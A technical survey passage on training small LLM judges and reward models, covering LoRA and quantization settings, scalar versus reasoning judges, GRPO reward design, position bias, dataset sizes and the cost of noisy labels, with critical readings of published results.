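Sidahmed and colleagues concluded that LoRA matched full fine-tuning at the largest model size and fell slightly short at the smallest. Their conclusion about the largest size is a little generous, because LoRA's accuracy, averaged over the four ranks, was 0.9 to 1.7 points lower on three of the four tasks. Accuracy showed no steady trend with rank, as one would expect if learning preference labels takes little capacity. On harmlessness it was 76.0%, 78.7%, 79.1% and 75.0% at ranks 1, 4, 8 and 16, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise.

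A more recent experiment, reported in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), used a judge-like task and many more runs. The task was to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and the models were a 400M encoder, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and a 400M decoder, which reads left to right like most language models. The experiment used 29,095 labelled prompts and 15 random seeds for most setups. With the learning rates fixed in advance, rank-16 LoRA scored 2.1 to 2.8 points lower than full fine-tuning.

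The team then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder. Each method did best at a quarter of its original rate, which preserved the tenfold ratio between the two. LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate. At five times the original rate, its accuracy fell to 68.0%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. In 15 new runs at the best rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, well within the 2-point margin the team had set for calling them equivalent. The team did not repeat the search on the decoder, the more common design for judges.

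The original LoRA learning rate may have been too high because of how the adapter's output was scaled. Alderete and colleagues divided α = 64 by the square root of the rank, which gives a multiplier of 16. The more common α = 32 divided by the rank gives a multiplier of 2 at the same rank, so a learning rate copied from one convention to the other can be far off.

They also trained the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, and expected this longer target to put LoRA further behind full fine-tuning. Instead, LoRA gained 4.0 points and matched full fine-tuning, at 82.7% against 82.6%. Training on a meaningless sentence of the same length did not help. The training targets totaled only about 1.1 million tokens and the adapter had 8.1 million weights, so it probably had plenty of capacity for them. Dense labels therefore don't necessarily put LoRA at a disadvantage when the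 dataset is of ordinary size.

### What 4-bit weights cost

Neither of these judge experiments used a 4-bit base, so the evidence on quantization comes from other tasks. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compared 54 pairs of safety-benchmark scores, each pair from the same model in NF4 and in BF16. The difference was usually small, with a median of 1.7 points and a mean of 2.6, but the largest was 20.7.

Training can repair some of the damage. *QeRL* trained 3B and 7B models on GSM8K with GRPO and reported these accuracies:

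| Setup | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 16-bit | 61.2% | 76.3% |
| Untrained, NF4 | 57.5% | 70.5% |
| LoRA, 16-bit base | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| LoRA, NF4 base (QLoRA) | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| LoRA, MXFP4 base | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| LoRA, NVFP4 base | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| LoRA, NVFP4 base with added noise | 83.7% | 90.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.4% | 91.2% |

Before training, NF4 quantization lowered the 3B model's score by 3.7 points and the 7B model's by 5.8. After training, the gap had closed at 3B and narrowed to 3.1 points at 7B.

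Verma found no clear loss at 32B. After 100 GRPO steps with rank-64 LoRA, the NF4 model averaged 0.525 on AIME 2024 and the 16-bit model 0.500, over four seeds each. The test is too small to establish the parity Verma claims. With thirty questions and four seeds, each model gave 120 answers, of which 63 were correct for NF4 and 60 for 16-bit. The uncertainty on the 2.5-point difference is about ±13 points, so the result is consistent with NF4 being anywhere from 10 points worse to 15 points better.

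The untrained model was also evaluated with four seeds, which suggests that the seeds vary the sampled answers and not the training. If so, the comparison includes only one training run per format. Verma had earlier claimed a 6.7-point advantage for 16 bits from a single seed, a difference of two questions, but withdrew the claim after running the other seeds.

Verma's larger tests are more informative. On the 1,319 GSM8K questions, the model scored 91.7% in NF4 and 92.1% in 16 bits, which makes a loss of more than about 2.5 points unlikely. On 500 MATH problems it scored 77.0% in NF4 and 78.6% in 16 bits, but on 1,000 problems from another set it scored higher in NF4, 17.3% to 15.8%. These results suggest that any loss at 32B is small, at least in mathematics.

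### Whether quantization noise helps

*QeRL* claims that rounding errors can even improve reinforcement learning. The errors flatten the model's probabilities over the next token, so it samples more varied outputs and may find better solutions. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the quantized models' rewards rose quickly within 200 steps, while 16-bit LoRA took more than 500 steps to improve.

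In *QeRL*'s GSM8K table, NVFP4 was the only 4-bit format whose models beat their 16-bit counterparts, although the paper states that 4-bit models consistently do so. NF4 tied at 3B and lost at 7B, and MXFP4 lost at both sizes. If rounding errors helped in general, NF4 and MXFP4 should have gained too.

The harder problems give a similarly mixed result. These are average scores on four benchmarks:

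| Setup | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 16-bit base | 35.7% | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| LoRA, NVFP4 base | 37.0% | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| LoRA, NVFP4 base with added noise | 36.4% | 42.0% | 45.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 37.3% | 43.3% | 46.2% |

Quantization alone changed the average score by −0.8 to +1.3 points. Deliberately adding noise helped at 14B and 32B but not at 7B, and almost two-thirds of the 4.2-point gain at 32B came from AMC 23, a benchmark with only 40 questions. Deliberate noise may help a policy explore, but there is only weak evidence that rounding errors do.

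The theory predicts no benefit for a judge that learns from fixed labels, because the judge has nothing to explore. *QeRL* also notes that noise often harms supervised training.

### Default settings

These settings are a reasonable starting point for a judge with up to about 30,000 labelled examples.

| Setting | Starting point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | All attention and feed-forward matrices | Attention-only adapters did worse in tests by Thinking Machines Lab, and by Dettmers and colleagues |
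| Rank | 16 | Sidahmed and colleagues found no trend from 1 to 16; *QeRL* found similar reward curves from 16 to 128 |
| Scaling | α = 32, divided by the rank | Thinking Machines Lab could not improve on it |
| Learning rate | Ten times the full fine-tuning rate, then tune | Thinking Machines Lab's sweeps; Alderete and colleagues' search |
| Batch size | 16 to 32 | LoRA's disadvantage was small at 32 |
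| Base weights | 16-bit if they fit, otherwise NF4 | NF4 cost 0 to 3 points in *QeRL* and had no clear cost in Verma's tests |

The learning rate deserves most of the tuning effort. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* warns that people who switch to LoRA often keep their full fine-tuning rate, which is far too low. Hugging Face uses 2 × 10⁻⁴ in its supervised example, while the best rate in Alderete and colleagues' search was 5 × 10⁻⁵, with a larger multiplier. Trying 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ covers that range. Training an 8B judge once costs around $10 by the previous section's estimate, so three rates with three seeds each would cost about $90.

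A judge trained to imitate long critiques may need a higher rank, particularly with hundreds of thousands of examples. Hugging Face recommends 256 for supervised training, but on an 8B model an adapter of that rank has 0.7 billion weights and needs about 11 GB for training, which would raise the QLoRA total from 12.4 GB to about 23 GB. Rank 64 adds only about 2 GB, so it makes sense to try that first and use a higher rank only if it improves accuracy on held-out labels.

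An 8B judge with a 16-bit base needs about 23 GB, so there is little reason to quantize it on an 80 GB card. NF4 is more useful on a 24 GB card, for a judge near 30B, or when the judge shares a GPU with a policy. In those cases, the judge should be tested in the format it will run in, because moving an adapter trained on NF4 weights to a 16-bit base could change the judge's scores.

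## The kinds of small judge and how each is trained

Small judges come in four common designs, which differ in what the judge outputs and how it learns.

| Design | Output | What training minimises or rewards | Text written per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One number | Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of responses | None |
| Single-pass rating | Probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 | Cross-entropy against a target spread over nearby digits | None |
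| Reasoning judge taught by imitation | Reasoning, then a score or verdict | Cross-entropy on a stronger judge's text | Usually hundreds of tokens |
| Reasoning judge trained with GRPO | Reasoning, then a score or verdict | Reward for agreeing with a known label | Usually hundreds of tokens |

An 8B judge needs about 3.2 × 10¹³ operations to read 2,000 tokens of input, which takes about a tenth of a second on an H100 at 30% of its peak speed. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes half as many operations but adds about five seconds, because the GPU reads all 16 GB of weights for each new token. Grading many outputs at once reduces the extra time per output, because the GPU can use each read of the weights for the whole batch.

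### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model reads a prompt and one response and returns a number, r. It replaces the language model's output layer, which scores every vocabulary entry, with a single row of weights that computes r from the internal state at the last token. QLoRA training updates every weight in this row along with the adapter.

The labels usually record which of two responses is better, not how good either one is. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, converts the two scores into the probability that the preferred response wins:

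P = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

loss = −log P

Here sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

| Margin (r_chosen − r_rejected) | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Only the margin between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The scores therefore have no fixed zero point. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, but a fixed cutoff, such as accepting every answer above 2, may not mean the same thing for different prompts.

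The size of a pair's gradient on the scores equals the probability assigned to the wrong response. A pair with a margin of −3 therefore has about twenty times the gradient of a pair with a margin of 3. This helps when the label is right, but it gives mislabelled pairs a lot of influence.

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness by splitting a human preference dataset into four groups by label quality and training a scalar model and a reasoning judge on each. When trained on the two cleaner groups, the scalar model did as well as the reasoning judge or better. When trained on the other two, its accuracy dropped sharply, sometimes to below chance, while the reasoning judge lost less accuracy. The quality ratings came from another reward model, so the worst groups probably contained many reversed labels, and a model that learned those labels faithfully would score below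 chance.

Much smaller models can also do this job. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained TinyRM encoders with 150M and 400M parameters. A fill-in-the-blank format worked better than the usual method of adding a scoring layer. The encoder reads the instruction, both responses, and then a sentence ending in a blank, which it learns to fill with 0 or 1 using cross-entropy loss. So TinyRM is, strictly speaking, a comparison model rather than a scalar reward model.

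Three 400M TinyRM specialists, for chat, reasoning and safety, together scored 86.4% on RewardBench, a public test for judges, compared with 91.0% for a 70B reward model. They were slightly ahead on reasoning (91.2% to 90.6%) and well behind on chat (78.8% to 89.7%). A single 400M model trained on all three areas scored 75.6%. The comparison with the 70B model favours TinyRM somewhat, because TinyRM is given both responses together, while the official test scores each one separately. Full fine-tuning of a 400M model takes about 6.4 GB of memory, not counting activations, so a judge this small doesn't need QLoRA.

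### Ratings read from a single pass

A language model can also rate a response without a new output layer. The prompt asks for one digit from 0 to 9, and a short program takes the model's next-token probabilities for the ten digits, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the expected value of the digit. If 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 7.1. Nothing is sampled, so the same input always gets the same score, and two responses rarely tie. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used expected scores as rewards for this reason, including for judges that reason before scoring.

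*TRACT* (2025) explains that the expected value is the best single guess under squared error if the probabilities are right. Ordinary fine-tuning does not train the probabilities well for this purpose, because it only raises the probability of the labelled digit. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the label is 5, the fine-tuning loss treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong.

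Training on the squared error of the expected value fixes that, but the error can be zero even when the probability is on the wrong ratings. Suppose the expert's rating is 7. A model that puts all its probability on 7 has zero error, but so does one that splits it evenly between 5 and 9, or puts 7/9 on 9 and 2/9 on 0. These alternatives also make the model's rating more sensitive to small changes in its raw scores. If the raw score for the digit 9 rises by 0.5, the rating of the model that splits its probability between 0 and 9 rises from 7 to 7.67.

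*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* avoids this problem by specifying the whole distribution. The project fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B with a rank-16 adapter to rate critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and decision theory. Its target is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating y, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the target q and the model's probabilities p:

q(k) ∝ exp(−(k − y)² / 2σ²)

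loss = −Σ q(k) log p(k)

For a rating of 7 and a width σ of 1, chosen here for illustration, the target is:

| Digit | 0–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.243 | 0.401 | 0.243 | 0.054 |

A model that splits its probability between 5 and 9 now has a very high loss, because it assigns almost no probability to 7. A model that matches the target is also much less sensitive to changes in the raw scores, so the same rise of 0.5 in the raw score for 9 moves its rating by only 0.07.

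The bell curve distorts ratings near the ends of the scale because it cannot extend past 9. With the same width, a perfectly trained judge would return 8.48 for a response rated 9 and 7.87 for one rated 8. The responses stay in the right order, but the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.61. A narrower curve would reduce the distortion.

*TRACT* and *REAL* both describe regression-aware fine-tuning, an alternative that keeps the squared error and adds a term for the probability of the labelled digit. This term also penalises the degenerate solutions.

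The main weakness of single-pass rating is that the judge cannot check anything step by step. This matters more for some tasks than for others. For the untrained 27B model, written reasoning lowered the ranking error only from 0.108 to 0.100.

### Imitating a stronger judge's reasoning

A small judge that reasons before scoring can learn by imitating a stronger one. The stronger judge writes its reasoning and verdict for each training example, and the small judge trains with cross-entropy to predict that text token by token.

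*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the teacher and Qwen3 models of up to 8B parameters as the students. Longer reasoning made better judges. The table shows how closely three 8B students agreed with the teacher, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance (100 is perfect agreement).

| Teacher's reasoning effort | Average length of student's reasoning | Agreement |
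|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Going from 43 to 200 tokens added 6.1 points, and a further increase to nearly five times as many tokens added only 3.3.

A student trained by imitation can learn to write like its teacher without learning to reach the same scores, because the score is a single token in a target of about 980 and so accounts for roughly 0.1% of the terms in the loss. After imitation training, 5–10% of the students' outputs repeated themselves, never stopped, or broke the format in some other way.

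Copying another model's judgments can even make a judge worse. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, to imitate judgments by Llama 3.1 70B, and its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 49.1% to 42.9%. By contrast, in *Think-J*, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on only 707 examples with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 raised its RewardBench score from 68.8% to 76.5%.

The quality of the teacher probably explains much of the difference. In *Think-J*, replacing R1's reasoning with that of DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, made the results substantially worse. The starting points also differed, since CompassJudger had already been trained to judge and so had more judging ability that further training could damage.

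### Rewarding correct judgments with GRPO

GRPO needs only the correct score or verdict for each example, not a reasoning text to copy. The judge writes several judgments of the same response, and a program rewards each according to how close its score is to the label. For scores from 0 to 9, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* uses

reward = (81 − (predicted − true)²) / 81

and gives −1 for an invalid output. The number 81 is the largest possible squared error. An error of 2 still earns 77/81 = 0.95, which looks like very weak feedback, but GRPO compares rewards only within a group. Suppose the true score is 7 and the judge samples four judgments:

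| Predicted score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | +1.26 |
| 6 | 0.988 | +0.70 |
| 5 | 0.951 | −0.98 |
| 9 | 0.951 | −0.98 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the contrast, and the 81 cancels out. Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but skip this division, so the advantages would stay between −0.02 and +0.03, and the scale of the reward would matter.

A malformed output again removes most of the contrast between the valid judgments. If the fourth judgment above were malformed, the advantages would be +0.60, +0.59, +0.54 and −1.73, so the judge would learn to write valid outputs but almost nothing about accuracy. If 5–10% of outputs are malformed, about 34–57% of eight-sample groups would contain at least one malformed output. This may be why the team found that GRPO helped mainly by reducing malformed outputs to below 1%.

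That improvement took a lot of compute. Imitation took about 80 A100 GPU-hours per pass through the data, for two or three passes. GRPO took about 640 GPU-hours per 100 steps, and the best judges came after 100 to 200 steps, so GRPO would take about three to seven days on a single node with eight A100s. Using GRPO alone lowered agreement with the teacher from 85.9 to 85.1 for the 4B model and from 89.3 to 86.0 for the 8B model.

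The choice of reward affects what the judge learns. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4B judge to grade each response in a pair from 1 to 5, across 47 language varieties. When only exact grades were rewarded, the judge ordered 58.3% of pairs correctly. Adding half credit for grades that were off by one lowered this to 51.5%, perhaps because the judge could safely give both responses a middling grade. A bonus for the right order, without half credit, raised it to 60.5%. Combining the bonus with half credit gave 60.0% and the most accurate grades.

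*REAL* instead computes the reward from the expected score. Because this score is a smooth function of the digit probabilities, training can correct them directly by backpropagation and use reinforcement learning only for the reasoning. On a 32B model, this raised the correlation with the true scores by 0.084 over a supervised baseline.

A judge that guesses between A and B is still right half the time, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a bonus for good reasoning to every correct verdict. A second model lists the points a sound critique should cover and marks each as matched (m), missing (u) or incorrect (e). The bonus is proportional to 2m / (2m + u + 2e), so a critique with three matches, one omission and one mistake gets 6/9 = 0.67 of the maximum. The method beat plain GRPO on all seven benchmarks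 with both a 4B and a 12B judge. The training updated only LoRA adapters but used 32 GPUs.

### JudgeLRM, Think-J and J4R

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained 3B and 7B judges on 100,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. The work fits on a single node, with four A100s for the 3B and eight for the 7B. The judge scores two responses from 1 to 10, and its reward has four parts:

- Format: +1 for a valid output, and −0.5 or −1 for an invalid one.
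- Order: +2 for ranking the responses correctly, −1.5 otherwise.
- Accuracy: +1 for two exact scores, or +0.6 if the order is right and the errors add up to 2 or less.
- Confidence: +0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as large as the true gap.

The confidence part rewards exaggeration. If the true scores are 8 and 5, predicting 9 and 5 earns 3.8, while predicting 7 and 5 earns 3.6, although both are off by one. *Think-J* reports that its own judges similarly drifted towards extreme scores, and it limits its preference-strength scale to 1–3.

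On PandaLM, a test with human labels, the 7B judge matched the human labels 78.3% of the time and the 3B judge 77.7%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same models gave 73.6% and 70.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.7%. The paper bases its claim to have beaten R1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The 7B judge's F1 was 75.1, compared with 72.5 for R1. On the test set that GPT-4 labelled, as it had the training data, agreement improved much less over supervised fine-tuning, by 1.7 points for the 7B judge and 0.1 for the 3B. Rewarding longer reasoning lowered the 7B judge's F1 on PandaLM by 3.7 points.

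These gains may not carry over to harder material. Xu and colleagues tested JudgeLRM-7B on JudgeBench, where it scored 33.7%, below the 38.9% of the untrained model it started from. Frequent formatting errors partly explain the low score.

*Think-J* first trains on the 707 imitation examples described above and then applies reinforcement learning. Its most useful result is a comparison of several training methods on the same data, about 9,800 examples built around a human preference dataset. The table shows RewardBench accuracy.

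| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, verdict only | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| Supervised, verdict only | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| Supervised, imitating correct reasoning | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| GRPO | 84.1% | 85.3% |

GRPO scored highest with both models, but it beat the scalar reward model by only 0.2 points on Llama, compared with 8.0 on Qwen. The supervised results also vary widely between the two models, which suggests that some of these runs had poor settings. The offline method trains the judge to prefer good reasoning over bad, using pairs prepared in advance. It scored 0.9 to 2.0 points below GRPO but is easier to run on a small machine, because the judge doesn't have to generate text at every training step. At 32B, *Think-J* raised accuracy from 86.5% to 90.5%.

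J4R is a 7B judge that Xu and colleagues trained on about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to reasoning problems. It addresses position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1 and an incorrect one receives 0, plus or minus 0.5 for the format. The judge writes 16 judgments for each order of the two answers. Each judgment's advantage is the sum of one computed within its own order and one computed across all 32 judgments.

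This helps, for example, when a judge always picks the first response. Its 16 verdicts are all right in one order and all wrong in the other. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders as separate groups, so the verdicts within each group all earn the same reward and give no training signal. When advantages are computed across all 32 verdicts, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1.

*J4R* counts a JudgeBench pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. Its method raised accuracy from 49.1% to 56.9%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary GRPO on data balanced between the orders. The share of pairs where the judge chose the same response in both orders rose from 68.9% to 81.1%. Using only the comparison across all 32 judgments did not improve accuracy, so both parts of the advantage seem necessary.

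The paper's headline improvements of 6.7% over GPT-4o and 9% over the next best small judge are relative. Averaged over three benchmarks, the gains are 3.2 and 4.2 percentage points. Specialising also lowered accuracy on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness from 83.3% to 77.8%.

J4R's reasoning is short, about 270 tokens, so it can be sampled repeatedly. A majority vote over 30 J4R verdicts used as much computation as one verdict from a 32B reasoning judge, and scored 64.9% compared with the larger judge's 54.3%.

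### When reasoning is worth the cost

Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, so the same model can be compared in both modes. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested untrained Qwen3 judges on RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. The table below gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it. The last column gives the average compute with reasoning, relative to the same model without it.

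| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% | 2.2× |
| 1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 1.8× |
| 4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% | 1.8× |

Reasoning added about 10 points on average at every size. Showing the 4B model seven solved examples instead of having it reason added 4.5 points and took 8.2 times the compute. The exception was safety, where a written rubric raised the 4B model to 95.3% without reasoning. Reasoning also made the 4B judge's verdicts more consistent under irrelevant changes, such as swapping the responses or adding a claim that most people prefer one of them. Average consistency rose from about 85% to 91%.

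The compute figures understate how long reasoning takes because they count operations, not time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, measured how many tokens the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models used on three benchmarks. They also found the largest gains in mathematics and code, with little or no gain, and sometimes a loss, in safety and factual knowledge. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, but it could hurt when it led the judge to consider irrelevant factors. They propose a router that selects which examples the judge should reason about, within a fixed budget.

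The 0.6B model scored below 50% on hard chat and safety, even with reasoning. TinyRM's 400M safety specialist scored 89.3% after training, so this weakness seems to apply to small models that are only prompted, not to fine-tuned ones.

Fine-tuning can also shrink the benefit of reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, training made the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning judges much smaller when they scored single responses. But the gap barely changed for 8B judges that compared two responses, from 79.8% against 85.0% before training to 90.0% against 94.8% after. Reasoning and non-reasoning judges behave very differently when used as rewards.

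### Scoring one response or comparing two

A *pointwise* judge scores one response at a time, while a *pairwise* judge sees two together. Whitehouse and colleagues tested eight untrained models both ways, each time asking for a grade from 1 to 5 for every response. All eight did better with pairs. Qwen3-4B ordered 40.5% of pairs correctly when it graded the responses separately and 57.1% when it saw them together, and GPT-4.1 improved from 41.7% to 59.2%. Adding three graded examples to the pointwise prompt barely improved the ordering.

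Ties may explain part of the gap, because responses graded separately on a five-point scale often get the same grade. The *MENLO* experiments did not include expected scores, which would break most of those ties.

Pairwise judging takes much more compute than pointwise judging inside GRPO. A group of G outputs needs G pointwise judgments, but comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2. That is 28 comparisons for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16, or twice as many if the judge sees both orders. Each output's reward is its share of wins against the others. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* used groups of 8 and found that training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge. At 1,000 tokens of reasoning per comparison, the judge would write at least 28,000 tokens per prompt for a group of 8.

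Comparing each output with one fixed reference answer reduces the number of judgments to G. But the reward is then only a win or a loss, so the outputs in many groups will tie, especially if the reference is much better or worse than the policy's outputs. Alternatively, a very small judge that writes no reasoning can make all the comparisons. Even though it reads two responses each time, a 400M encoder uses less computation for 28 comparisons than an 8B reward model uses for eight scores.

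## The labelled data a small judge needs

Each training example for a judge contains a prompt, one or two responses, and a label, which can be a rating, a verdict or a written critique. Some examples also include a rubric or a reference answer. The judge should see everything a person would need to reach the same verdict. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc et al., 2025) trained judges to assess answers that a model has to base on retrieved documents. Its 24B judge scored 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, which tests this skill (guessing scores 50%). Leaving the documents out of both the labelling and the training examples lowered the score to 56.9%.

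### Where the labels come from

Labels can come from people, from a stronger model, or from the way someone constructed the example.

Human labels take the most work. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a separate guideline for every pair and required them to look up factual claims and have code run. The annotators could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

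The team then used strong models to label many more pairs. Each labelling prompt included similar pairs that people had already labelled, and the team merged the verdicts of several models to limit the bias of any one. It also added more pairs like those the current judge got wrong or was unsure about. For each human-labelled pair the judge got wrong, the team fetched eight similar unlabelled pairs. For each pair the judge got right, it fetched ⌈8(1 − p)⌉, where p is the probability the judge gave to the better response. A pair with p = 0.9 therefore brought in one new pair, and a pair with p = 0.6 brought in four.

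Data can be built so that its labels are known without anyone's opinion. J4R's pairs of correct and incorrect answers are one example. Another method is to corrupt a good answer, for example by changing a number or adding an unsupported claim, but these planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make on their own.

*RAGferee* gets some labels from how the data was built and others from a model. If the team could not find the full document behind one of the passages that supported an answer, it marked the question as unanswerable, which made a refusal the better response. This gives harder cases than pairing a question with irrelevant documents, but some labels may be wrong because another document could contain the answer. For the other questions, DeepSeek-V3 checked whether each candidate answer was relevant and whether the documents supported it. The better answer in a pair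 had to pass both checks, and the worse one failed at least one.

### Dataset sizes that have worked

Judges for a narrow skill have needed far fewer examples than general ones. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 examples for a general judge, where earlier ones had used 600,000 to 900,000. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026) used about 70,000 human ratings from three tasks. *EnGRICH* (Li and colleagues) used 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques.

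| Judge | What it judges | Training examples | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual reasoning judge | Critiques of arguments | A few hundred | Experts |
| *RAGferee* | Answers based on documents | 4,000 | Construction and DeepSeek-V3 |
| J4R | Answers to reasoning problems | About 10,000 | Known correct answers |
| Yu and colleagues | General quality | 40,000 | Synthetic data |
| *EnGRICH* | General quality, code, mathematics, safety, writing | 60,000 | Existing preference datasets |
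| Ghari and colleagues | Summaries, safety, book recommendations | About 70,000 | People |
| JudgeLRM | General quality | 100,000 | GPT-4 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | General quality | 26 million | People, and models guided by their labels |

These judges were evaluated on different tests, so the table shows how much labelled data people have used, not the minimum each task requires. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the judge fixed are more informative.

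Coman and colleagues used QLoRA at rank 16 to train four models of 7B to 24B parameters on different amounts of data. With 500 pairs, the models' average accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench was higher than that of most earlier scalar reward models. With 1,000 pairs, it was higher than that of every earlier judge, including the best scalar model, which had trained on 80,000 general pairs and scored 59.7%. Accuracy was highest with the full training set of 4,000 pairs, so the results don't show at what point more data stops helping.

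The small dataset produced a narrow judge. On RAG-RewardBench, another test of answers based on documents, the 24B judge scored 61.5%, compared with 74.1% for the best general model. Coman and colleagues suspect that this test mostly measures general preferences, because their judges improved when they removed the documents from it. But the 24B judge scored 47.7% on the test's general harmlessness questions, slightly below chance. None of the 4,000 training pairs covered harmlessness, so the training data is at least part of the explanation.

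Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much a policy can gain from a judge trained on M comparisons. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The expected gain in quality is then at most

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

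where K limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. The logarithm appears because the policy is in effect choosing the best of the responses it has comparisons for, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If K is large and p is 0.01, the limit is 2.5σ with 1,000 comparisons, 3.3σ with 10,000 and 3.9σ with 100,000.

The team tested this with a 70B reward model as the gold evaluator and Qwen3 judges of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in the policy's gain and fitted better than a straight line or a plain square root. The experiments used only 1,000 prompts, so they provide less evidence about the value of adding new prompts.

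The formula also suggests why broad tasks need more data. Only the product pM matters, so if a task is ten times as broad and each comparison is relevant to a tenth as many prompts, the judge needs ten times as many comparisons to reach the same limit. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a simplification, but *RAGferee*'s results fit the same pattern. Splitting a broad task among several specialist adapters can keep each dataset small.

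More data helps only if the labels are good. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a seed set of 80,000 carefully chosen ones did not improve the model, but correcting reversed labels did. After curation, the 0.6B judge averaged 70.9% on seven benchmarks, close to the 71.6% of an earlier 70B reward model. The best 8B Qwen3 judge averaged 79.3%.

### What wrong labels cost

If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, a perfect judge that chooses between two responses scores only 90%. More generally, if a judge is right with probability a and a fraction e of the labels is wrong, its expected score is

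score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

because the judge also gets credit when it and the label are both wrong. Random errors therefore shrink the differences between judges as well as lowering their scores. With 10% wrong labels, two judges that are really 10 points apart appear to be only 8 points apart.

Wrong labels make each training example less informative. A clean preference label contains at most one bit of information, and a label that is wrong with probability e contains 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). This gives a rough estimate of how many noisy labels it takes to replace a clean one.

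| Wrong labels | Labels needed to match 10,000 clean ones | Score of a perfect judge | Score of a judge that is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 100% | 85% |
| 5% | 14,000 | 95% | 81.5% |
| 10% | 19,000 | 90% | 78% |
| 20% | 36,000 | 80% | 71% |
| 30% | 84,000 | 70% | 64% |

With enough data, a judge can still learn to rank responses correctly when some labels are randomly flipped. If 10% of labels are wrong, the Bradley–Terry loss on a clear-cut pair is lowest when the judge gives the better response a probability of 0.9, or a margin of 2.2. The judge is less confident but still prefers that response. Aouad and colleagues likewise found that random noise lowers the curve without changing its shape.

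Systematic errors are worse than random ones because the judge can learn them. If labellers prefer longer answers whatever their content, more labels will strengthen that preference in the judge. A test set from the same labellers will not reveal the problem. A judge that scores above 90% on a large test set with 10% wrong labels has probably learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

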